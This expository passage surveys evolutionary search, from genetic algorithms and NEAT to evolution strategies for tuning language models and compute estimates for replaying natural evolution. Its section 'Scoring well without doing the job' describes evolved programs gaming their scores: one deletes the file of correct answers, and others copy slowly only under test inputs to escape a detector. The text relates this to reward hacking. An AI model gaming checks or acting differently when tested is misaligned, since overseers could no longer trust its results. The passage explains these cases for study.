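Rechenberg also found a rule for the size of the steps. They should grow if more than one trial in five is an improvement and shrink if fewer are. Near the optimum, most large steps make the result worse, so the rule reduces the step size. Later versions of the method use populations, and researchers have used them to train neural networks.

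### One generation of a genetic algorithm

John Holland of the University of Michigan gave recombination the central place in his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. His genetic algorithm works on strings of digits. Suppose a hiker can carry 10 kg and has given each possible item a number of points for usefulness:

| Position in string | Item | Weight (kg) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
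| 1 | tent | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | food | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | stove | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | sleeping bag | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | jacket | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | torch | 1 | 1 |

A 1 means that the item goes into the bag. The fitness is the total of the points, or 0 if the bag is too heavy. The algorithm starts with four random strings:

| String | Weight (kg) | Fitness | Chance at each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100001 | 6 | 11 | 31% |
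| 001110 | 8 | 14 | 40% |
| 110100 | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| 010010 | 6 | 10 | 29% |

For **selection**, the algorithm draws four parents, with chances in proportion to fitness. Say it draws 001110 twice, and 100001 and 010010 once each.

**Crossover** cuts two parents at the same random place and swaps their ends. Cutting 1000|01 and 0011|10 after the fourth digit gives 100010 and 001101.

**Mutation** flips each digit with a small probability. If it flips only the third digit of 100010, the result is 101010, which represents a tent, a stove and a jacket.

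The four new strings score 19, 12, 9 and 15, so the average fitness has risen from 8.75 to 13.75. The string that scores 15 scores higher than both its parents through crossover alone. The string that scores 19 is the best possible, although it needed a lucky mutation. A computer could try all 64 ways to pack six items, but with 60 items there are about 10^18 ways.

Holland argued that crossover spreads short groups of digits that do well together. A six-digit string can be cut in five places, so two neighbouring digits stay together four times out of five, while every cut separates the first digit from the last. The order in which a person lists the items therefore affects the search. Crossover also helps little when good parts of different solutions don't fit together, as when two half-full bags combine into one that is too heavy.

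### Evolving programs

John Koza of Stanford University applied the same idea to programs in his 1992 book *Genetic Programming*. *Minimalist Genetic Programming* (2026) credits him with seeing that many learning tasks amount to finding a program, and with using evolution to search for it. Koza wrote each program as a tree, in which every branch is a complete expression. Crossover swaps a random branch of one program for a random branch of another, so the result always runs.

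Suppose the target is a formula that gives 3, 7 and 13 when x is 1, 2 and 3. One parent is x × x + 3, which gives 4, 7 and 12, a total error of 2. The other is (x + 1) × 2, which gives 4, 6 and 8, a total error of 7. If crossover swaps the 3 in the first for the (x + 1) in the second, one child is x × x + (x + 1), which has no error. The other child is 3 × 2, which gives 6 for every x, a total error of 11. Minsky had said that credit must go to functional groups of instructions, and a branch such as (x + 1) is one of these groups.

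By 2003 Koza had counted 36 results that he considered competitive with human work. Twenty-one of these, many of them electronic circuits, matched or did the same job as patented inventions, and he thought two others were new enough to patent. The circuits are small, but they are impressive because a few researchers produced them with one general method.

Ordinary software is harder to evolve. According to *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002), most genetic programming systems did not even allow loops or recursion. Without these, a program that sorts ten names has to spell out every comparison, and it can't sort a thousand. *New Evolutionary Computation Models and their Applications to Machine Learning* (2021) reports some good results but says that genetic programming in general cannot generate large programs. This failure gave a 2018 paper its title, *Why We Do Not Evolve Software*. *Minimalist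 Genetic Programming* proposes dropping the evolutionary search and deriving programs step by step, an approach modeled on a linguistic theory of how people build sentences.

### Controllers and bodies

Evolution has done better at controlling simple bodies. *The Genesys System* describes simulated ants that had to follow a crooked trail of black squares, with gaps that grew harder along the way. The random ants of the first generation could move and sense the square ahead but could not follow a trail. After 100 to 200 generations, a large fraction of the population was nearly perfect. The method worked for both finite-state machines and small neural networks. A typical population was about 65,000 ants, so a run tested between 6 and 13 million, using a parallel computer with about 16,000 processors.

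Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* presented creatures whose bodies and nervous systems had evolved together. Their bodies were made of blocks in a simulated physical world. The genetic code was a diagram of parts and connections, and a connection could lead back to the same part. One description of a leg segment could therefore produce a whole leg, and a mutation to that description changed every segment at once. Each part had its own small control circuit, which the program copied along with the part.

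Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on swimming, walking, jumping, following a light, or winning a cube from an opponent. A run of 100 generations with 300 creatures took about three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors. That is at most 30,000 tests, or about three and a half days of simulated time if each test lasted ten simulated seconds. Some swimmers paddled with flippers and others wriggled like snakes, although nobody had designed either motion. But each creature did only the one task its fitness function measured.

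Sims's diagrams had left open the problem of how to cross two networks of different shapes. Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen addressed it with NEAT (2002), a method that starts with networks that have no hidden units. Mutations change weights, add a connection, or split a connection by inserting a new unit. Each new connection gets a serial number when it first appears. If one parent has connections 1, 2, 3 and 5 and the other has 1, 2 and 4, the program can match up 1 and 2 and take the rest from the fitter parent. New structures usually do badly at first, so NEAT groups similar networks into species and has them compete mainly within their own species, which gives their weights time to adjust.

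NEAT solved "exclusive or", which a network without hidden units can't compute, in all 100 runs, after testing 4,755 networks on average. A harder task was to balance two poles of different lengths on one moving cart without information about their speeds. NEAT needed about 33,000 tests, compared with 169,000 for the best earlier method and 840,000 for another. These results show that growing a network from almost nothing greatly reduces the search, but both tasks need only a handful of units, so the results don't show that the method can produce a large network.

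### An antenna in orbit

The best-known practical result is an antenna that NASA engineers evolved for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites. Each antenna's genetic code was a short program for bending wire, with commands such as "go forward one centimetre" and "turn 30 degrees". A simulator calculated how strongly each antenna would transmit in the required directions and how well it matched the transmitter. The first round took about ten hours on 80 personal computers.

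The winning antenna looked like a bent paper clip. On a model of the spacecraft, a pair of evolved antennas had an efficiency of 93 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for a pair of conventional antennas designed by a contractor. The planned orbit then changed, so the antenna had to transmit in different directions. The engineers changed the fitness function and had a new design within about a month. The satellites carried it into space in March 2006.

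Evolutionary search was well suited to designing this antenna. A few bends in a wire describe the whole design, and the simulator was fast and accurate. There was also no obvious gradient to follow, because the next improvement might be an extra branch. The engineers had a conventional antenna to compare with the evolved one, which makes this better evidence than most demonstrations in the field.

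### Rediscovering how to learn

Chalmers doubted in 1990 that backpropagation could evolve without a genetic code that was very complex or rigged to produce it. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) came close to settling that doubt. Researchers at Google gave the search about 65 mathematical operations, from addition to matrix multiplication, and started with empty programs. Each program had three parts: one set up the memory, one made a prediction, and one changed the memory when given the right answer. In each cycle, the search took the best program from a small random sample, added a randomly altered copy of it to the population, and removed the oldest program.

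Even for a trivial task, perhaps only one in 10^12 such programs is a good learner. The tests were small enough for one processor core to run up to 10,000 candidates a second, but blind search at that rate would still take about three years per success. Evolution did much better than blind search on the harder tasks. On examples labelled by random "teacher" networks, it found neural networks that trained by gradient descent.

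The team then evolved programs to tell apart two kinds of object in small photographs. The best program got about 84 per cent right on new pictures, compared with 82 per cent for a simple hand-designed neural network and 78 per cent for a method without hidden units. The search also adapted programs to the training conditions. It added noise when training examples were scarce, which keeps a network from memorising them, much like switching off random units in AlexNet, and it made the learning steps shrink over time when training had to be quick.

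This result is the most striking that evolutionary search has produced in machine learning, because the search started with so little. The starting point did include the division into three parts, so people had already decided that a learner should predict first and then correct itself. The search mostly found methods that were decades old, and a laboratory that wanted better image recognition in 2020 had no reason to use it.

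### Scoring well without doing the job

Selection acts only on the score, so if there is an easier way to a high score than the one the designer intended, a long enough search will probably find it, as with Fogel's machine that called every number "not prime". When Sims selected creatures for speed over the ground, some runs produced tall, rigid towers that fell over, because falling is a fast way to move in a short test. Other creatures gained energy from errors in the simulated physics.

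Evolutionary software repair can also produce programs that score well without working. In one case, the fitness function ran each repaired program and compared its output with a file of correct answers. A random change made one program delete that file and print nothing, so the comparison found no difference and the program received a perfect score.

Charles Ofria, who studied evolution in populations of self-copying programs, wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system tested the mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the surviving mutants did not copy themselves when they received inputs found only in the test, then copied quickly in the main population. Ofria made the test inputs look like the ordinary ones, and the rates levelled off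 for a while. Then programs appeared that sped up only some of the time, at random, and some of them passed the test.

None of these programs had a plan. Ofria's test removed the fast copiers it could detect, so only those it couldn't detect remained. A designer can repair a fitness function only after noticing the trick, which is much easier with a falling tower than with a program that behaves well in the test. Reinforcement learning can fail in the same way, since a reward is also a score. Still, evolution needs no access to the inside of what it scores, and engineers have sometimes used its tricks to find faults in their simulators.

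### Small designs and cheap tests

The successes have several features in common. Antennas, circuits and pole-balancing networks are small enough that a random change has a fair chance of helping, and a simulator can score each design in seconds or less. A design that partly works scores higher than one that fails, so the search can make gradual improvements. In most cases nobody could calculate a useful gradient, because the changes included adding a part or rewiring a circuit.

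Large programs lack most of these advantages. If a program needs 1,000 correct lines, a version with 900 of them usually fails its tests, just as a random program does. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) uses a language model to propose the edits, as Sygkounas and colleagues did, but that model had already learned to program from text that people wrote.

Evolutionary search alone has produced nothing like general intelligence. An evolved checkers player reached expert level around 2000, but it could only play checkers. No system evolved from random beginnings can hold a conversation or write a program of ordinary length, both of which language models do routinely.

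### Has anyone tried it properly?

Some researchers reply that these experiments left out what made natural evolution so productive. An engineer who evolves an antenna sets a goal and stops when the search reaches it. Natural evolution has no final goal and keeps producing new kinds of organism, each of which changes the conditions for the others. Researchers call such a process open-ended.

People have tried to run evolution on computers since the first ones were built. *Digital Genesis* (2015) describes how the mathematician Nils Barricelli, working at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1953, filled a computer's memory with numbers that copied themselves under simple rules and had no task to perform. Around 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray started his system Tierra with one hand-written program of 80 instructions that copied itself. Copying errors soon produced parasites with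 only 45 instructions, which had lost the copying code and used their neighbours' instead. Hosts that resisted the parasites followed, though Ray had designed neither. But the programs stayed tiny, and after a while few important new features appeared.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued that pursuing a goal directly can prevent a search from reaching it. They evolved networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze in which the direct way to the exit led into dead ends. With closeness to the exit as the fitness function, only 3 of 40 runs solved the maze. With "novelty search", which instead scored each robot by how far its final position was from those earlier robots had reached, 39 of 40 runs solved it. The result shows that a natural-looking fitness function can be badly misleading. It depends on the maze being small, though, because a search for new positions must eventually reach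 the exit when there are few other places to go. A search through all possible programs could keep finding new but useless behaviour forever.

POET, a system that Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley published in 2019, addressed this by evolving the tasks as well. It made random changes to obstacle courses, kept new ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for its two-legged walkers, and sometimes moved a walker from one course to another. Some of the resulting courses were too hard for walkers trained only on them, but walkers that had first trained on other courses could cross them. In 1961 Minsky had said that a machine would need a graded sequence of problems to reach hard ones, unless it began with advanced resources or used "fantastic exploratory processes" like those of organic evolution. POET produced such sequences without a teacher, but its designers still fixed the kinds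 of obstacle in advance, which limited the courses it could produce.

In a 2017 essay, Stanley, Lehman and Lisa Soros called open-endedness a grand challenge that most of the field had never heard of. In 2019, Clune proposed that algorithms which generate their own learners and training environments might be the fastest way to general AI. They are right that hardly anyone has tried this at scale. A POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. If each core performed 10^10 FLOP per second, the run used about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 a year later.

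Lack of computing is only part of the explanation. Language models attracted money because they improved predictably with size. Tierra and its successors tended to level off, and researchers don't agree on how to measure whether an open-ended system is still making progress. A much larger run might behave differently, but nobody yet knows how much larger it would have to be.

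## Why does evolutionary search cost more than learning?

Each trial in an evolutionary search produces one number, the variant's score, whereas backpropagation produces one number for every parameter with about as much arithmetic as three trials. Every parameter affects the score, so a search can extract some information about all of them by comparing many variants. For evolution strategies, a short calculation shows how many variants this takes.

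### Estimating a slope from scores

The version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied to language models starts each round from one parent. It makes variants by adding noise to the parent, scores them, and moves the parent by this rule:

new θ = θ + α × average of (Zᵢ × εᵢ) over all N variants

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | the parent's parameters, a list of d numbers |
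| N | the population, or number of variants in a round |
| εᵢ | the random direction for variant i, a list of d numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 |
| σ | the size of the noise; variant i has the parameters θ + σεᵢ |
| Zᵢ | variant i's score minus the population's average, divided by the population's standard deviation |
| α | the size of the step |

The parent moves towards each variant that scored above average, whose Z is positive, and away from each one that scored below average. The program then discards all the variants and draws new ones.

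The arithmetic is easier if the search tests each direction twice, once adding the noise and once subtracting it, and weights the direction by the difference between the two scores divided by 2σ. Suppose a system has two parameters and a gradient of (3, 1), which the search doesn't know. If the search draws the direction (1, −0.5), the score changes along it at a rate of 3 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 2.5. The pair of trials measures this rate, so the direction contributes 2.5 × (1, −0.5) = (2.5, −1.25). A second direction, (0.5, 1.5), has a rate of 3 and contributes (1.5, 4.5). The average of the two contributions, (2, 1.625), is a rough estimate from four trials of a gradient that backpropagation would compute exactly.

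The gradient estimate gets worse as the number of parameters grows. Let G be the length of the true gradient, and let u be the component of a random direction ε along that gradient.

1. The pair of trials measures a rate of G × u, so the direction contributes G × u × ε.
2. Along the gradient, this contribution is G × u². The average of u² is 1, so the estimate is right on average, with an average squared error of 2G².
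3. Along each of the other d − 1 axes the right answer is 0, but the contribution is G × u × v, where v is another random number. The squared error there averages G².
4. One direction therefore has a total squared error of 2G² + (d − 1)G² = (d + 1)G². Averaging N independent directions divides this by N.

The squared error is thus (d + 1)/N times the squared gradient. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about 1/√(1 + (d + 1)/N). A cosine of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. With a billion parameters and 30 directions, (d + 1)/N is about 33 million, and the cosine is about 0.00017.

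| Directions (d = 10^9) | Trials | Cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 0.00017 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.0032 |
| 1 million | 2 million | 0.032 |
| 1 billion | 2 billion | 0.71 |

In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) proved a more general form of the error formula and tested it on small pieces of a real language model. For a block of 256 parameters and 8,192 directions, the formula above gives a cosine of 0.985, and they measured 0.980 to 0.984 using slightly noisier directions.

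The derivation assumes that the score changes linearly over the distance the noise covers and that the trials come in pairs. Pairing cancels whatever both trials share, such as the parent's score. Qiu and colleagues instead used single trials and subtracted the population's average score. According to Kaya and Hashemi's formulas, N single trials treated this way are about as accurate as N − 1 pairs, so the cosine hardly changes.

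A small cosine means that nearly all of each step goes sideways. This would do no harm on a flat surface, but if the surface curves downwards equally in every direction, each sideways movement lowers the score. The best step is then shorter than an exact gradient step by a factor of 1 + (d + 1)/N, where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of directions, and the expected gain shrinks by the same factor. With a billion parameters and 30 directions, a search would need about 33 million rounds to gain as much as one exact step.

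### When the score has no slope

Some problems have no slope to estimate. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan studied an extreme case in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). They imagined an organism whose network has 20 switches and which benefits only if all 20 are right. There are about a million (2^20) possible settings, and one with 19 right switches is worth no more than one with none. Selection therefore can't favor any organism over another until one has all 20 right by chance.

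Hinton and Nowlan then let the organisms learn. Each of the 20 genes could fix its switch on, fix it off, or leave it open. At the start about half the genes were open, and the rest were equally likely to be right or wrong. During its life, an organism made up to 1,000 random guesses at its open switches and stopped if it found the answer. Its fitness was 1 plus 19 times the fraction of guesses it had left. For an organism with no wrong genes, the expected fitness depends on how many switches are open:

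| Right genes | Open switches | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.9 |
| 15 | 5 | 19.4 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 |

Learning lets evolution progress gradually, because each additional right gene halves the number of settings an organism has to search. In a simulated population of 1,000, wrong genes almost disappeared within 50 generations, even though offspring inherited only their parents' genes, not the settings their parents had found by guessing. Many switches stayed open to learning, since an organism with five open switches needs only 32 guesses on average and gains little from having another fixed genetically.

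A thousand organisms with 1,000 guesses each can make a million guesses in the first generation, about as many as there are possible settings. Guessing still saves effort if a guess takes far less effort than producing a new organism, as it does for animals. A computer that has to run a full test for every guess may save no computation.

### Video games in 2017

In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used an evolution strategy to train networks with at most a few million parameters to play Atari video games and control simulated robots. After an hour of training on 720 processor cores, their networks scored higher on 23 of 51 games, and lower on 28, than networks trained for a day with a standard reinforcement learning method. Evolution needed 3 to 10 times as much play to match that method on most games, but each step of play took only about a third as much computing because there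 was no backward pass.

The main gain was speed. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores, compared with 11 hours on 18 cores. Both runs used roughly 200 core-hours, so the method spread the work across more cores without reducing it. The work spreads well because computers generate "random" noise from a starting number called a seed. Processors that have each other's seeds can recreate each other's noise and need to exchange only scores, while a learner that spreads its work has to exchange whole gradients.

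*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum population of 1,440, while Qiu and colleagues put it at 10,000 or more. The robot experiment used 1,440 cores, so the smaller figure may be a count of processors and the larger a count of trials. With a million parameters and 10,000 directions, the cosine is 0.1, so success at this size fits the derivation.

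Felipe Such and colleagues at Uber went further that year, using a genetic algorithm without crossover to train networks with more than four million parameters. In each generation, the program made 1,000 new networks by adding noise to copies of the best 20. The algorithm was competitive on 13 Atari games after a billion frames of play, five times as many as DQN, the best-known reinforcement learning method for these games, used. But when the group simply generated networks at random and kept the best, this also beat DQN on three of the 13 games. Good networks must be fairly common for those three games, so they are a weak test of whether evolution can handle large networks.

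Reinforcement learning was easier for evolution to match than learning from labelled examples, because it also has to estimate the gradient of the reward. It tries random actions and uses backpropagation to make the successful ones more likely, but one reward at the end of a game may have to cover thousands of actions. The noise in the estimate grows with the number of actions. In an evolution strategy, the noise depends on the number of parameters rather than the length of the game. This difference matters for language models, which often produce thousands of words before getting a single reward.

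### Thirty variants for billions of parameters

By the derivation, moving from millions of parameters to billions should have required populations about a thousand times larger. Qiu and colleagues used 30. They tuned language models, meaning that they trained already pretrained models further on a particular task. The main task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The reinforcement learning column gives the best of five versions:

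| Model | Parameters (billions) | Before tuning | Reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.7% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 10.0% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 31.2% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.4% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 3.2% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

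The evolution strategy used the same settings for every model, while the researchers searched for good settings for each reinforcement learning run. Evolution had no such lead in mathematics. On 500 competition problems, three models tuned by evolution scored 76.6 to 80.6 per cent, and three published models tuned by reinforcement learning scored 78.0 to 80.6 per cent.

In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for short answers. Reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers added a penalty for drifting from the original model. The evolution strategy didn't do this, even without the penalty. Their explanation is that the strategy rewards a group of models with similar parameters, and a trick that works for one exact set of parameters usually fails when they change slightly.

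Qiu and colleagues call this the first success of evolution strategies in tuning all the parameters of models this large. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as an evolution strategy, because in 2023 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues had already tuned models with up to 66 billion parameters, using a single pair of trials per update. They usually scored a model by the probability it assigned to the right answer, which changes smoothly, whereas Countdown answers are either right or wrong.

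Sarkar and colleagues made large populations practical with a method called EGGROLL. A language model stores most of its parameters in large grids of numbers. Ordinary noise for a 4,096 by 4,096 grid takes about 16.8 million random numbers per variant. EGGROLL draws one column and one row of 4,096 random numbers each and multiplies them to make a full grid of noise, so it needs only 8,192. All the variants share the calculation with the original grid, and each adds a small correction. Training became about a hundred times faster at large populations, and the largest population was 1,048,576. Kaya and Hashemi calculated that EGGROLL's simpler noise raises the squared error by only 0.098 per cent for a grid of this size.

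Kaya and Hashemi, from a different group, published a successor to EGGROLL called LOO-ROLL in September 2026. EGGROLL tests each direction with two variants, while LOO-ROLL uses one and compares its score with the average of the other variants. On the largest model they tested, which had 14 billion parameters, LOO-ROLL completed 523 updates in about 29 hours and EGGROLL completed 200. The model trained with LOO-ROLL then solved 52.8 per cent of the 500 competition problems, compared with 44.7 per cent for the one trained with EGGROLL.

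### Why so few may be enough

The small populations estimate the gradient no better than the derivation allows. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculated that with 7 billion parameters and 30 variants, a model moves about 15,000 units sideways for every unit uphill. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) tracked two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, over 500 updates. The squared distance from the start grew at a rate within 4 per cent of that of a pure random walk, yet the models improved at their tasks.

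The most likely explanation is that most of the sideways movement is harmless. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* that a pretrained model's score curves noticeably in only a few directions, and that the number of these directions doesn't grow in proportion to the model's size. Pretraining has already given the model its grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge. On this view, tuning only has to adjust how the model uses them, and noise in the other directions barely affects the score.

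This would reduce the computation the search needs. In Dailey and colleagues' formula, the score lost to noise is α²/(2N) times the curvature summed over all directions. If every direction curves equally, the loss grows with the number of parameters. If only 1,000 directions matter, the search behaves as though the model had 1,000 parameters. With 30 variants, the cosine within those directions is about 0.17, a thousand times larger than for a billion parameters.

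Several results support the hypothesis. When Dailey and colleagues repeated single updates with different population sizes, the average gain rose at first and levelled off at a population of about 30, although larger populations continued to reduce the noise. LOO-ROLL has about half of EGGROLL's squared error for the same number of trials, but in Kaya and Hashemi's experiments this made no clear difference to the results in 13 of 14 comparisons. LOO-ROLL's advantage came from using fewer trials per update and making more updates. A better estimate of the gradient evidently stops helping once noise no longer reduces the gain much.

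Model size also has the opposite effect from what the simple derivation predicts. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion parameters needed a population of at least 32 variants to keep improving on school arithmetic problems. With 8 or 16, its score eventually fell. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters depended much less on population size.

The hypothesis still lacks a direct test. Liang and colleagues measured how often random changes improved a model, not the curvature in all directions. They found that small populations of variants still included some that beat the original model, for models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Dailey and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that study, later found that training doesn't depend on such improvements. The parent model improved even during long stretches of their runs when all 30 variants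 scored worse than it did.

This is possible because random directions made up of billions of numbers all have almost exactly the same length. If curvature lowers every variant's score by about 10 points over a step of that length, variants that lean slightly uphill might lose 9.9 points and others 10.1. Subtracting the average removes the shared loss and leaves the small differences, which still show the slope. With smaller noise, some variants beat the parent, but the model trained more slowly because tiny irregularities in the score obscured the differences.

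### Disputed comparisons and lost skills

Other groups confirmed that evolutionary search can tune a large model with a population of 30, but they did not confirm that it beats reinforcement learning. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, usually by a few points.

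The largest gap was on Countdown with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, where evolution reached 15.2 per cent and GRPO reached 37.6. Qiu and colleagues had reported a similar 16.8 per cent for evolution on this model, but no more than 14.9 for any reinforcement learning method. The two groups' results therefore differ mainly on reinforcement learning, which is sensitive to its settings. Qiu and colleagues' comparison probably understates what reinforcement learning can do, at least for this model.

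Hoy and colleagues got results closer to Qiu's on a model with 4 billion parameters. After 300 updates, evolution beat GRPO on all four tasks, for example by 78.6 to 74.5 per cent on Countdown. They estimated that evolution took 11 times as much computing as GRPO. With 100 updates the ratio was 3.7, and evolution still led on three of the four tasks. Evolution needs less memory because it has no backward pass, so it can suit someone whose graphics processor has too little memory for ordinary training.

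Both groups also found that evolution made models worse at tasks outside their training. In Abdi and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on Countdown with evolution reached nearly its best score after about 200 updates. Further training barely improved that score, but the model's accuracy on an older test of common sense kept falling, eventually by about 10 per cent. With GRPO, that accuracy remained stable. When Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in a row, its score on a broad knowledge exam fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with evolution and rose to 78.3 per cent with GRPO.

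These losses limit how far the hypothesis about harmless directions applies. A direction can be flat for Countdown and still matter for general knowledge, and the Countdown score doesn't measure that damage. By the end of the four tasks, evolution had moved the parameters 94 times as far as GRPO had. A larger population would reduce the drift, because the squared distance of the random walk is proportional to 1/N, but it would require more trials.

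*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues from the same geometry that evolution strategies are "ineffective and unstable" when applied directly to all of a language model's parameters. The measurements agree with its premise that nearly all of each update is off target. But several groups have improved models this way, which contradicts its conclusion that such updates are ineffective. Its proposed remedy, searching a smaller space that contains useful directions, could still reduce the drift.

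The number of variants needed also depends on the score. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that coarse scores need larger populations. If a test only counts right answers, many variants tie, and their scores don't show which is better. The paper attributes failures at small populations to Z's division by the standard deviation. With two variants, Z is always +1 for the better and −1 for the worse, so a difference due to luck moves the parent as far as a large, real difference.

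### Starting from random parameters

If small populations work because of pretraining, a search that starts from random parameters should usually need many more variants. Small networks on easy tasks can be exceptions. Dailey and colleagues used a population of only 16 to train a network of 60,000 parameters from a random start to read handwritten digits.

For language, the main evidence comes from Sarkar and colleagues, who used EGGROLL to pretrain a model from scratch with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. They found that large populations were necessary. Their best loss was 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a model trained by backpropagation (lower is better).

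This experiment is not a fair comparison of evolution and learning. The evolved model was a tiny recurrent network, which reads text one step at a time, and its parameters were 8-bit whole numbers. The other model was a transformer with ordinary decimal parameters, trained with the simplest form of gradient descent, which generally works poorly for transformers. The experiment does show that evolution can train a network that backpropagation can't train directly, because rounding to whole numbers leaves no useful gradient.

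Each update used 16 pieces of text. If each variant read one piece, an update with the largest population took about a million forward runs. Backpropagation on the same 16 pieces takes about as much arithmetic as 48 forward runs, so evolution would have used roughly 22,000 times as much computation per update.

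## How much computing would it take to repeat natural evolution?

Natural evolution produced human intelligence from organisms that had no brains. No evolutionary search on a computer has come close, but none has had comparable resources. Evolution has had more than half a billion years since the first nervous systems, and a vast number of small animals. Several researchers have tried to estimate how much computing a search on that scale would take.

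### If blind evolution could do it

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that intelligent animals should give engineers great confidence that they could match evolution "in short order", just as birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible before people built aircraft. David Chalmers, who had evolved learning rules in 1990, put the argument formally in 2010. His premises were that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and that if evolution can do that, people probably can too, before long. He concluded that people will probably build human-level AI before long.

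In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) separated two arguments that this reasoning conflates. Both assume that human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce.

According to the argument from problem difficulty, if evolution, a blind search, found a design for intelligence, such designs can't be very rare or well hidden, so clever engineers should be able to find one by some unspecified method. Shulman and Bostrom note that this optimism about engineers has to come from outside the argument. Someone with enough of it doesn't need the evolutionary evidence, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution couldn't solve.

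The argument from evolutionary algorithms adds the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to do as much searching as natural selection did. We can test this premise with arithmetic.

### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom counted only nervous systems. Engineers can run their computers on electricity, so they don't have to repeat the long evolution of the chemistry that powers living cells.

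About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, they would have 10^24 in total. This estimate is high, because most insects are smaller and may have only a few thousand neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied it by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total. Before farming, there were fewer than 10^7 people, each with fewer than 10^11 neurons, so together they had less than a ten-millionth of all neurons.

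Shulman and Bostrom had the simulation cover a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, and allowed one year to run it. The computer must therefore simulate 10^25 neurons at a billion times their natural speed, which is as much work as 10^34 neurons at normal speed. The rest depends on how much detail each simulated neuron needs:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per second for one neuron | FLOP per second for the whole simulation | Total FLOP over the year |
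|---|---|---|---|
| Highly abstract | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Simple | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Very detailed | 10^10 | 10^44 | 3 × 10^51 |

The last column is the rate multiplied by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year. This total is the same for a run of any length, since a slower computer would do the same work over a longer time.

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. The high end follows from their inputs, but the low end is a thousand times too small. It would require simulating a neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second. They say that abstract neuron models need 100 to 1,000 times less computing than simple ones, and they may have applied this reduction to 1 operation per second instead of 1,000.

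The slip affects their comparison with real computers. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16 FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. They wrote that even a century of such progress would not close the gap. But a century at that rate would multiply computing power by about 10^15, enough to reach 10^31, the low end of the range they printed. Reaching the corrected figure of 10^34 would take about 120 years, so it supports their conclusion better than the printed one.

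### Counting worms

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a simpler estimate in a 2020 draft report. The report forecast when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra looked for clues in six "biological anchors", which are estimates of the computing needed to train such a system, based on the brain, the genome or evolution. The largest was all the computation that animals' nervous systems have ever done. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the sum:

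10^16 seconds × 10^21 creatures × 10^4 FLOP per second for each creature = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra used the nematode, a tiny worm, to represent the average ancestor. The best-studied species has 302 neurons, but nematodes are so numerous that together they perform about 10^25 FLOP per second. Seven billion people, at 10^15 each, perform about 7 × 10^24. There were also few or no people for most of the past, while the number of tiny animals probably stayed about the same.

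The inputs are heavily rounded. For example, 10^16 seconds is about 320 million years, roughly half the time since neurons appeared. That factor of two matters less than the uncertainty in the number of nematodes, which could be anywhere from 10^20 to 10^22.

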